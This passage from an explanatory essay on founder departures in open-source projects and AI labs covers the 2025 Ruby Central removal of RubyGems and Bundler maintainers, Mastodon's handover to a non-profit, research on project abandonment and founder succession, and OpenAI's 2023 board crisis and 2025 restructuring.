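Arko left a paid advisory role in June but stayed on call for the site and kept working on the tools. Giddins gave notice on 18 August. A week later Arko announced rv, a tool he and Giddins were building that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. The next day Haught told the committee that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal.

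### September and October 2025, day by day

The September dates follow the access logs, which use Universal Time, so American accounts put some of the events a day earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Haught asks Shibata to change the GitHub permissions. Swandale and another leading developer, David Rodríguez, oppose pushing Arko out of the open-source work. |
| 10 September | Shibata removes Arko, Giddins and Emde as administrators of the whole account and adds Haught. |
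| 14 September | Emde proposes written rules, including votes on removing people. Arko says he will get his permissions back with or without Ruby Central's approval. |
| 16 September | Shibata restores all three. Haught keeps his new access, and the maintainers agree to a truce. |
| 17 September | On a video call, four developers tell Haught that a Ruby Central employee should not have this access. |
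| 18 September | Ruby Central's board decides to remove Arko and Giddins. Haught removes them from the account, along with Emde and Rodríguez. |
| 19 September | Shibata removes Ellen Dash, who resigns and publishes her account. Ruby Central says it will hold administrative access temporarily. |
| 23 September | Josef Šimánek, who still has access, removes himself in protest. |
| 24 September | Shibata cancels an invitation to Rodríguez, who has said he will not return. |
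| 30 September | Arko tells Ruby Central that he can still get into its servers. |
| Early October | The six departed maintainers start a rival index, gem.coop. |
| 9 October | Ruby Central publishes a review of Arko's access, and he replies the same day. |
| 10 October | Ruby Central discloses a legal letter in which Arko claims the Bundler trademark. |
| 17 October | Yukihiro Matsumoto, Ruby's creator, announces that the language's core team will take over the two tools. |
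| 24 October | Ruby Central answers questions it has collected from the community. |
| 26 October | The six offer to transfer their rights in the projects to Matsumoto. |

Dash called this a "hostile takeover". In her account, which Tsai (2025) quotes, Shibata removed "every other maintainer" in the first round. The logs show a smaller change, in which three people lost control of the account as a whole but could still administer the code and update the site. For the second round, though, the logs support much of her complaint, because Emde and Rodríguez lost all their access even though they were not leaving Ruby Central.

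Haught had meant only to reduce the four developers' access. He didn't realise that removing them at the account's top level would expel them, or that they would have to accept a new invitation before he could undo it. Less than an hour after his first emails, he wrote to apologise and said the board had forced him to act because of legal risk. Swandale invited Emde back that evening, but Shibata cancelled the invitation 14 minutes later. Nobody gave most of the affected people a reason. Schneeman writes that Ruby Central avoided being direct because it feared a walkout, and that this silence contributed to the walkout that followed.

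The logs are better evidence than anyone's memory, but outsiders cannot check them because, as Brockmeier points out, GitHub shows these roles only to members with sufficient access. Schneeman also presents his work as an account of what Ruby Central's people experienced, and says the same events can be seen in other ways.

### Security, ownership and money

Ruby Central's *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025) justified the removals by citing a fiduciary duty to protect the software that Ruby programmers depend on. Ruby Central did have a security problem to fix. Of the 15 developers who lost team memberships on 18 September, 14 had not contributed since 2022, including two who had never contributed. Members of those teams could update the site, change who owned a package or reset passwords. An attacker who stole one inactive member's login could have done serious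 damage, and that same month a phishing attack on a maintainer compromised packages in the much larger JavaScript index.

But this argument supported closing dormant accounts and controlling the servers, and it did not require taking the code from people who worked on it every week. Arko argued that Ruby Central could have forked the tools at any time. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025) answered that no fork could be the official, secure version while individuals could publish the packages from any source. That is a fair point about who may publish under an established name, but Ruby Central ran the index and could restrict publishing there, as it did when it revoked the maintainers' access to the two packages. It could also have moved the private server files to its own account before removing anyone, a step Haught said he was exploring after the removals.

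Ruby Central's claim to own the projects was weaker still. It pointed to introductory files in the repositories, which described it as managing the tools since the merger. But the maintainers had written policies that let them decide who joined or left. *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* (Arko, 2026) quotes a message from the day of the second removals in which Haught himself wrote that taking control of the whole codebase was "not proper or correct given the existing model".

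The maintainers' position had a flaw too. On the 17 September call, they said that people should earn administrative control by contributing code, and that those who already had it should choose who else got it. That rule may suit a code library, but it is a poor one for a service that holds personal data, because the people legally responsible for the data could not remove anyone. Ruby Central did not have legal agreements with everyone who had access to its servers.

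The removals also failed to cut off Arko's access. On 30 September, 12 days after losing his GitHub access, he reported that he could still reach the live service, according to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025). The programmer Joel Drapper published screenshots showing root access, the highest level of control over the servers. Arko (2025) says Ruby Central had never removed him from a shared password store. Ruby Central found no evidence of harm to user data in its own review, but said in March 2026 that an independent audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

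Ruby Central also published an offer Arko had made in August to cover the secondary on-call work, which cost about $50,000 a year, in return for server logs containing users' IP addresses. The directors thought this crossed ethical and legal lines. Arko answered that he wanted information only about companies, not individuals. The offer gave Ruby Central a reason to end its work with Arko, but not to remove Emde or Rodríguez.

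It is still unclear how much a sponsor influenced the decision. Ruby Central had budgeted $1.4 million for 2025 and then lost a $250,000 pledge from the software company Sidekiq, which objected to a conference speaker. The e-commerce company Shopify had committed $1 million over four years. Drapper reported in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that Shopify demanded control of the repositories as a condition of its support. Ruby Central denied that any sponsor had set a deadline or directed the board. A former Shopify employee said two ex-colleagues had assured him the company made no such threat.

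Yet Freedom Dumlao, a director who later became the board's president, had written that Ruby Central faced a deadline to put controls in place "or lose the funding". Schneeman thinks a meeting in early September, which some people blame, did not change the outcome, because Haught already wanted Arko gone in August. His evidence shows that Haught's plan came before the meeting, but it does not explain why the board acted so quickly on 18 September, or why it acted on the code as well as the servers.

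### The tools go to Matsumoto

LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership* (2025) quotes an announcement in which Matsumoto said he was acting to give the community "long-term stability and continuity". Ruby Central kept RubyGems.org and said it would share in managing the tools. Neither tool had belonged to the core language project before, and nobody consulted the six departed maintainers.

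They nevertheless offered him their claims, including trademark applications for the Bundler name in three jurisdictions, if Ruby Central would settle with them. *Ruby Core Team Assumes Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (Gooding, 2025) quotes a mediator, Mike McQuaid, who called the transfer "the best outcome that was actually attainable". Matsumoto had no better formal claim to the tools than Ruby Central, but people on both sides trusted him as Ruby's founder, and his standing calmed a dispute that the non-profit's legal duties had made worse.

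Ruby Central and Arko had not reached a settlement by July 2026. In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) writes that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him over his access to the servers, and that the two sides could not agree on whether a promise not to criticise should bind both. By his count, only two of the seven directors who approved the removals were still on the board, which continues to choose its own members. Two of the five current directors worked for companies that had joined Ruby Central's new sponsorship programme.

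Ruby Central said in 2026 that it was in "real financial jeopardy". It parted with its executive director and gave its directors operational jobs. In March the board had conceded that it should have involved the maintainers. Ruby Central had removed people partly to protect its ability to run the service, but in the conflict that followed it lost most of the people who knew how to run it.

Programmers saw little interruption. *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1* (SHIBATA, 2026) describes a November release with several defences against malicious packages, including a setting that skips versions published in the last few days. gem.coop, which is testing a similar delay, mirrors everything on RubyGems.org and lets developers publish under their own names. The maintainers' exit has therefore given users an alternative index, though it still depends on RubyGems.org for most of its packages.

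### Mastodon: a founder sells up and leaves

Eugen Rochko started Mastodon in Germany in 2016 and became the sole owner of the company that later ran it. The German tax authorities withdrew the company's charitable status in 2024. That year, its managers set up an American non-profit whose directors included the Twitter co-founder Biz Stone. In January 2025 they promised to move the name and other assets to a non-profit, so that no individual would own or control Mastodon.

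Rochko kept that promise on 18 November 2025. He resigned as chief executive, transferred the trademark and other assets to the non-profit, and stayed on as an adviser. Felix Hlatky, who had worked with him for years, became executive director. The organisation planned to make a new non-profit association in Belgium its permanent home, and the American body would oversee it in the meantime.

Mastodon paid Rochko €1 million, explaining that he had worked for less than a market salary. That comes to roughly €100,000 for each year he had led the project. He owned a well-known name and could have looked for a commercial buyer, though some donors may dislike their gifts going to a founder. The payment also left Rochko with no unpaid claim to bring up later, whereas Arko was still disputing his back pay and the Bundler name ten months after Ruby Central removed him.

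Rochko's reasons were partly personal. He found running a social network stressful and thought he had the wrong temperament for it. People compared him with the billionaires who owned rival networks, though he lacked their money and staff. He also wrote that too many founders' egos had damaged thriving communities, and that he understood why users wanted protection from him too. Unlike van Rossum, he had most of a year to prepare and could hand over to colleagues he knew.

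Mastodon's non-profit has less power over its users than Mullenweg has over his. Most Mastodon servers belong to other people, who can keep running them if they fall out with the non-profit. The non-profit controls the name, the official releases and two large servers, including the one that many newcomers join. A hostile director could do harm with these, but couldn't cut a competitor's customers off from updates as easily as Mullenweg did.

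### Who could act, and who accepted it

The WordPress Foundation could do very little without Mullenweg. Even if its other directors had outvoted him in September 2024 to keep updates going to WP Engine's customers, they would have had no server to send them from. The foundation had also already given Automattic the exclusive right to license the name to businesses. The power to appoint directors, which the OpenAI Foundation has over OpenAI, would have helped only if the appointees also controlled the website. The customers regained access only through a court order.

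Many of the people affected did not accept Mullenweg's decisions. *The WordPress vs. WP Engine Saga Continues* (Thomas, 2026) reports that about 8 percent of Automattic's staff left in autumn 2024. Automattic had offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed with him, so some may have left for the money. Others who objected probably stayed because they needed the job. In January 2025, Mullenweg disabled the WordPress.org accounts of several contributors who had called for a change in how the project was run.

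Ruby Central acted without the consent of Arko, the leading figure in Bundler, once Shibata had given Haught the permissions. It is much less clear that it could have acted against a large sponsor, given its finances and Dumlao's statement. It had operating control of the code for about a month, but the maintainers never accepted its authority, and it passed the repositories to somebody they did accept.

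Mastodon's non-profit can now legally overrule the founder, Eugen Rochko, and its authority is easier to accept because he gave it that power himself. Its independence from funders is harder to judge. The family of Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programmers' site Stack Overflow, gave €2.2 million towards the transition, more than twice what Rochko received. A gift already received leaves the directors freer than one a donor can withhold next year, as Sidekiq did with its pledge to Ruby Central. The directors' independence will remain untested until they refuse something that Rochko or a major donor badly wants.

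## What studies of many projects and companies show about departing founders

Python, Debian and Linux are well known partly because they lasted, and XZ Utils because of its backdoor. Most handovers get far less attention. To find out what usually happens, researchers have compared the histories of thousands of ordinary projects, read hundreds of files of written rules, and surveyed the heads of young companies.

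### The truck factor

A project's "truck factor" is the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck before the work was in trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it from the code's change history. They scored each developer's knowledge of each file by whether the developer had created it and how many of its changes they had made. Their estimate is the smallest number of developers who together are main authors of at least half the files. If Ana is the main author of four files in a ten-file program, Ben of three, Chloe of two and Dev of one, the truck factor is two, because Ana and Ben together cover seven.

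The sample was 1,932 projects drawn from the 500 most popular on GitHub in each of six programming languages. Of these, 57 percent had a truck factor of one and another 25 percent had a truck factor of two. Most of these projects would struggle to find five people who know the code well enough to sit on a council like Python's, so in this respect XZ Utils is much more typical than Python.

A project counted as having lost its key developers if all of them had made their last change at least a year before the project's most recent change. It counted as having recovered if at least one new person then became a key developer. In 86 percent of recoveries, only one new person did.

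Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on a much larger and less selective sample, and got very different results:

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,932 of the most popular projects | 36,464 projects with at least 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and 10 contributors |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Recovered, as a share of those | 41% | 27% |
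| Lost them and did not recover, as a share of all projects | 10% | 65% |
| Age of the projects that recovered | Younger than the rest | Older than the rest |

Popularity probably explains much of the gap, since more people have a reason to rescue a widely used project. The methods also differed. Avelino and colleagues left out projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained, which removed some obvious failures. Their definition also misses projects where all work stops on the same day, because the last developer made the most recent change. Their sample is more relevant to software that many people rely on, but its failure rate is probably too low.

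Both studies count developers as having left after a year without changes, but some later return. When Avelino and colleagues checked this cut-off, they found that 18 percent of key developers had at some point gone more than a year between changes. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of scientific software, cites earlier work that separates "sleeping" developers from "dead" ones and warns that activity measures often fail to distinguish them.

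Having more key people seems to help projects survive. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) compared how long scientific projects stayed active. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of core authors (about 2.7 times as many people, if the logarithm is natural) was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of a project going dormant at any given time. Promising projects also attract more people, so this doesn't prove that recruiting a second maintainer keeps a project alive. But it fits OpenSSF's advice not to depend on one person.

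### Who took over, and what got in their way

Avelino and colleagues emailed 144 people who had become key developers of recovered projects, and 33 replied. Just over half of those who explained their motives said they used the software themselves. Only five mentioned wanting to save the project.

A friendly and active owner or team was the most common help, named by 12 of the 29 who answered that question. This suggests that a founder who has stopped writing code can still help a successor a lot by answering questions and accepting changes. *Invisible Labor* (2025), an interview study of why long-term contributors leave, notes that volunteers are more likely to leave without notice or a transition plan because they have no employment obligations.

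Lack of time was the most common obstacle, followed by lack of access to the main repository, which five people mentioned. Some of the five said the maintainers were absent or had abandoned the project. These people lacked access, like the council in the example of Ruth's library, but they also lacked the formal control that the council had.

The survey reached only people who had succeeded. Someone who offered to help, never got access and gave up would not have been on the mailing list, so lack of access may have stopped a much larger share of would-be rescuers than the survey found.

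Newcomers, meaning people whose first change came after the key developers had gone, helped in 48 percent of the recoveries. Projects that accept only long-standing contributors would have lost many of these rescuers. But Jia Tan also appeared to Collin to be a newcomer offering to do the work, and the record of changes doesn't show whether a rescuer was honest.

### How written rules grow

Noori and colleagues collected the first and latest versions of governance files, which contain a project's rules, from 637 GitHub projects. The files dated from between 2014 and 2022. The researchers used language-processing software to break each sentence into parts. In "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap", the committee is the role, "ratify" is the action, and "must" makes the action compulsory. The researchers then grouped the roles and actions into categories and counted how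 many each project used.

On average, the number of role categories rose from 3.46 to 3.95 and the number of action categories from 3.86 to 4.46. Later files were usually longer, which left more room for different roles. Comparing equal numbers of sentences reduced the increases to about 0.22 and 0.23, so more than half of the growth came with the extra length. The balance between "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed.

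Mentions of oversight bodies rose from 1.6 to 2.7 percent of all role mentions in the rules. The researchers acknowledge that, with 20 categories of role, one such result could easily arise by chance. Mentions of a project leader fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent, a change too small to distinguish from none. The researchers conclude that projects neither strengthen nor dismantle the leader's position as their rules develop. The count alone can't support that conclusion, because one sentence giving the founder a veto can matter more than ten pages about reviewers.

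Permissions also outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to one. Explicit limits on a council's power, like those in Python's constitution, appear to be rare.

The study's measurements of change rest on at most 279 of its 637 projects, because the first and latest versions of the file dated from the same day in the other 358. The researchers also did not record whether or when a founder left. They assumed that founders led projects before the file existed. That is often reasonable, but some projects may have shared power informally for years before anyone wrote it down, and others may have adopted a charter that shared power while the founder kept the passwords.

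Oliveira and colleagues compared 133 roles defined in 54 governance files and found that the same title often covered different duties, and that nearly the same duties could appear under different titles. Software that groups roles by name will therefore put some unlike jobs together. Fifty of the roles were core maintainers, 20 belonged to steering bodies and eight to owners or founders. Four were emeritus positions, which honour people who have left. The emeritus title in one project, Tempo, carries no rights, so a founder who accepted it could leave respectably without keeping a veto.

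### Company founders

A company founder usually answers to a board, and success can make the board more likely to replace the founder. *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (Wasserman, 2003) traced the histories of 202 internet companies. A founder's chance of being replaced as chief executive rose sharply once the company had finished developing its product, and again with each round of outside investment. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) reported that half the founders of 212 American start-ups were no longer chief executive by the third year, and that fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public.

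The effect on the company is a separate question, which *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) illustrates with two founders. Lew Cirne gave investors three of the five board seats at his software company, Wily Technology. They replaced him, and his successor sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have done this himself, but he regretted the early decisions that led to his replacement, and he kept control of his next company. The founder of Steria, a French technology company, refused outside investment and stayed in charge, but his company grew much more slowly.

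Wasserman tested the trade-off with surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups between 2005 and 2012. He gave each company a control score, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most board seats. His main analysis took companies that had answered more than once and compared each with itself at different times, which rules out fixed differences between companies, such as the quality of the original idea, as explanations for the results.

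He reports that each extra point of founder control reduced the company's valuation by 17.1 to 22.0 percent, but he converted his statistical results slightly incorrectly. They imply that a company with an extra point was worth about 15 to 18 percent less. The range he reports is how much more a company with one point less was worth. The effect was strongest in companies at least three years old, and he found no clear difference between industries that need a lot of capital and those that don't.

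This is still a correlation. A company's promise may explain both its higher price and its founders' loss of control, because promising companies can attract demanding investors. Only 10 to 20 percent of the companies invited each year responded. The median company had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, so the results are a weak guide to AI labs that spend billions.

In 41 percent of the companies, the founders owned more than half the equity. Wasserman found no significant link between founders owning most of a company and either running it or controlling its board, which is relevant to how such labs arrange their shares. Investors can bargain for board seats without buying a majority of the shares. His score does not cover supervoting shares, so it can't be used to judge how they affect a company's value or its promises.

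### The projects that disappear

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted while overlooking those that did not. It can make a harmful arrangement look helpful. Suppose 200 projects lose their founders, all of them having promised to stay under a free licence. Half have a detailed charter and half have none:

| | Charter | No charter |
|---|---|---|
| Projects whose founder left | 100 | 100 |
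| Still active five years later | 30 | 60 |
| Still active and keeping the promise | 24 | 36 |
| Promise kept, as a share of active projects | 80% | 60% |
| Promise kept, as a share of all projects | 24% | 36% |

In this example, a project is more likely to both survive and keep its promise without a charter, perhaps because the charters took up time that a few tired volunteers needed for fixing bugs. A researcher who looks only at active projects will still recommend a charter, since 80 percent is better than 60, but a founder choosing an arrangement does not know whether the project will last.

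Noori and colleagues list survivorship among the limits of their study, since a project had to last long enough to publish a governance file and keep it available. The 2012 survey of forks and the famous cases have a similar problem. Python's council has lasted, but nobody has counted the projects that elected a council and then collapsed. Disasters can also become famous, as XZ Utils did, so the best-known cases are not simply the most successful ones.

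### Surviving without the purpose

Nearly all these studies measure activity or financial value, so even a complete sample would leave out how successors use their control, which matters most here. Redis stayed active after Sanfilippo left in 2020, so a count of code changes would suggest a successful handover. It would not show the company's decision four years later to drop the licence he had used. XZ Utils would have looked even healthier in 2023, when a capable newcomer, who planted a backdoor the next year, was writing code and publishing releases.

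A founder may keep a promise about the company's purpose by turning away investors who want to abandon that purpose. The company will then probably raise less money at a lower valuation, which financial measures can count as a loss. Wasserman's data don't distinguish this founder from one who turned investors away out of vanity.

A study of whether organisations keep their purpose after a founder leaves would need to record what each had promised at the time, follow the failures as well as the survivors, and check what the new leaders did when a promise became hard to keep. Haveman and Khaire (2004) came closer to this than most in *Survival beyond succession*, where they asked how strongly founders' beliefs had shaped American magazines published from 1741 to 1861. Many of these magazines existed to promote a religious or political cause.

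They expected a committed founder's departure to be more dangerous, because an equally committed successor is hard to find. They also expected losing an editor, who chose what to print, to matter more than losing a publisher, who managed the money. A sympathetic church or society might reduce the danger by helping to find a successor who shared the founder's beliefs. They confirmed that ideology strongly affected the link between a founder's departure and a magazine's failure, and that it changed how much the founder's job and outside affiliations mattered.

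But they too measured whether the magazine survived. If an anti-slavery magazine's founder left and the next editor filled it with fashion and short stories, the magazine would count as a success as long as people kept buying it.

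## OpenAI: a board that removed a founder and was replaced

OpenAI's founders tried to guard against that kind of drift. They set up the lab in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 they added a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

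### Musk fails to gain control

Elon Musk, another co-founder, had left the board in 2018. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and both he and Altman wanted to be chief executive. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also reports Altman's claim that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. That would have settled who succeeded Musk but left his heirs free to change OpenAI's mission.

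Altman says Musk resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI could succeed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the court saw an email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Musk presents himself as the defender of the original mission and says he stopped giving money because of deceptive conduct at OpenAI. The two men now run competing companies and gave these accounts while fighting each other in court, so neither is a neutral witness.

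Musk's exit prevented one person from controlling OpenAI but deprived it of a major donor, and Altman testified that it left the organisation in a very difficult position. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could raise money from investors instead. By 2023 Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion and was supplying the computers OpenAI depended on.

### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) said the board removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

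The directors had the legal right to do this. The non-profit's board governed all of OpenAI's activities, its outside members held no shares, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" about this structure when she joined the board in 2018 and believed it could resist pressure from investors.

On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed too, three days after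 voting for the dismissal, and apologised for his part in it. Some investors were exploring legal action.

On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. A speaker quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* says Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new directors.

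Nobody overrode the outgoing directors, who used their legal powers at every stage, including when they gave those powers up. As Altman pointed out in court, according to California Insider, they had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their own successors.

### Why the legal power was not enough

OpenAI's board could appoint a chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for that person, just as the council in the example of Ruth's library could approve a release but couldn't publish it. If everyone who signed the letter had left, 23 employees would have remained. Microsoft could also have withheld the computing capacity behind OpenAI's products, as Fortune (2023) noted.

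Employees who resign normally have to find work elsewhere, but Microsoft's offer made that much easier for OpenAI's staff. In their letter, quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, staff said Microsoft had assured them that there were positions for all of them. Unlike people who fork an open-source project, they could not take the code with them, but Microsoft was ready to pay for them to start again.

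According to the letter, the board had said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That view is defensible, since the charity exists to make AGI benefit everyone, not to keep a company alive. But OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work, because many of the same researchers would probably have continued it at Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority. The political scientist Sarah Kreps made a similar point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023), suggesting that Altman's removal might move fast commercial development out of OpenAI without slowing it.

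The board handled the dismissal badly, which could also explain its defeat. The directors acted quickly, did not warn important partners, and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They never gave the staff an example of what he had been less than candid about. Ruby Central made a similar mistake in 2025, when its silence about why it had removed maintainers helped cause a walkout. McCauley testified that OpenAI's directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

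If the board had published its evidence on the first day, it might have kept much of the staff on its side. Some employees may have signed the letter threatening to leave because their colleagues had, and at one point the directors were prepared to find out how many would actually go. But advance notice would have given Altman's supporters more time to organise, and Microsoft would still have owned the computers OpenAI relied on. The board's dependence on Microsoft and the staff made defeat likely in any serious dispute, and its poor handling of this one probably made the defeat faster and more complete.

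In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, recorded a few months later, Altman conceded that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that in practice it hadn't quite worked, which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He added that he had never wanted supervoting shares, which he had less need of after his reinstatement that November.

### What the directors were worried about

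The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that a loss of trust between Altman and the directors had caused the dismissal, and that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances had not. They also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, by then the chairman, told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith, Daily Journal reports.

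The summary is useful evidence, though the reviewers reported to a committee of the new board and OpenAI did not publish their full findings. It also agrees with Shear's statement, within days of the dismissal, that there had been no specific disagreement over safety.

The former directors' account makes it harder to separate trust from safety. Toner said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Toner also said Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working. McCauley testified about resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events", and said the directors doubted they could believe what Altman told them.

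Others who had worked closely with Altman also had doubts about him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board first chose to replace him, testified that he told different people opposite things, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had been weighing his own concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman denied in court that he had fostered a culture of lying and said he believed he was honest.

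These accounts are compatible with the review. The directors did not dismiss Altman over a particular dangerous model. But a part-time board learns about safety tests mainly from the people who run the company, and if it cannot trust them, it cannot know whether they are keeping a safety commitment. The events of November 2023 therefore show that the board was unable to insist on honest information, but they do not show whether it would have stopped a release.

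### The safety teams close

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, resigned in May 2024. Another group, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of it.

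By the end of 2024 OpenAI had closed both teams. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, testified that members could look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. She had also worried that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Of the three directors the board elected in March 2024, one had led a large charitable foundation, another had run Sony's legal department and the third headed the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

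OpenAI closed the team within 18 months of making it a four-year pledge of computing capacity, but that does not prove the team's work stopped. Altman had argued in the podcast that safety would increasingly occupy the whole company and could not be left to one group. That may be a sensible way to organise research, but it is a much weaker promise than the pledge. An auditor could check whether a team received a fifth of a known quantity of computing capacity, but nobody can measure whether a whole company is thinking about safety.

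### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed a structure that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to change the plan. Delaware's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

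Under the final plan, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. The Foundation's stake of about 26 percent was worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it’s full of holes* (2025). The Foundation can appoint the company's directors through a separate class of shares, Class N.

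The conditions are in the Delaware statement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), the advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, reviewed each one in early September 2026. The last column combines its findings with an appointment OpenAI made a few days later.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Position in September 2026 |
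|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | In force |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money | In the company's charter; the group doubts that the company follows it in practice |
| Model releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that passes the company's own tests | The committee had formally requested two delays |
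| Committee chair | Sits only on the Foundation's board, but may attend the company's board meetings | Zico Kolter holds the post |
| Another director who sits only on the Foundation's board | By late October 2026 | Paul Christiano, appointed that month |
| The mission and the Class N shares | The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission or weaken the shares, and California gets 21 days' notice | No known changes |
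| Public report on the mission | At least once a year | None yet |

The rule about safety decisions is unusually strong for a public benefit corporation because it bars OpenAI's directors from weighing profit at all. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. The restructuring also benefited investors by removing the cap on their profits.

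The need for the Foundation's consent entrenches OpenAI's mission, but it adds little protection if the same people sit on both boards. In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. If the company's board wanted to soften the mission before selling shares to the public, nine of the ten people it would have to ask for permission would be its own members.

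Those nine owe a different duty when they meet as the Foundation's board, and must take yearly training on it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, doubts that this is enough, because it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.

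The attorneys general are a more independent check. California's 21 days' notice of a change would give officials time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court. But the agreement doesn't let them veto the change, and the Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert itself in 2023, and its failure arguably supports his view more strongly than inaction would have. The new structure gives the Foundation clearer legal powers than the old board had, but it doesn't address the influence of the staff and suppliers who defeated that board.

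### Musk's lawsuit fails on a deadline

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the non-profit mission. He asked the court to remove both men from their positions, undo the restructuring and award damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

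After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk's suit won't settle that question unless an appeal court revives it.

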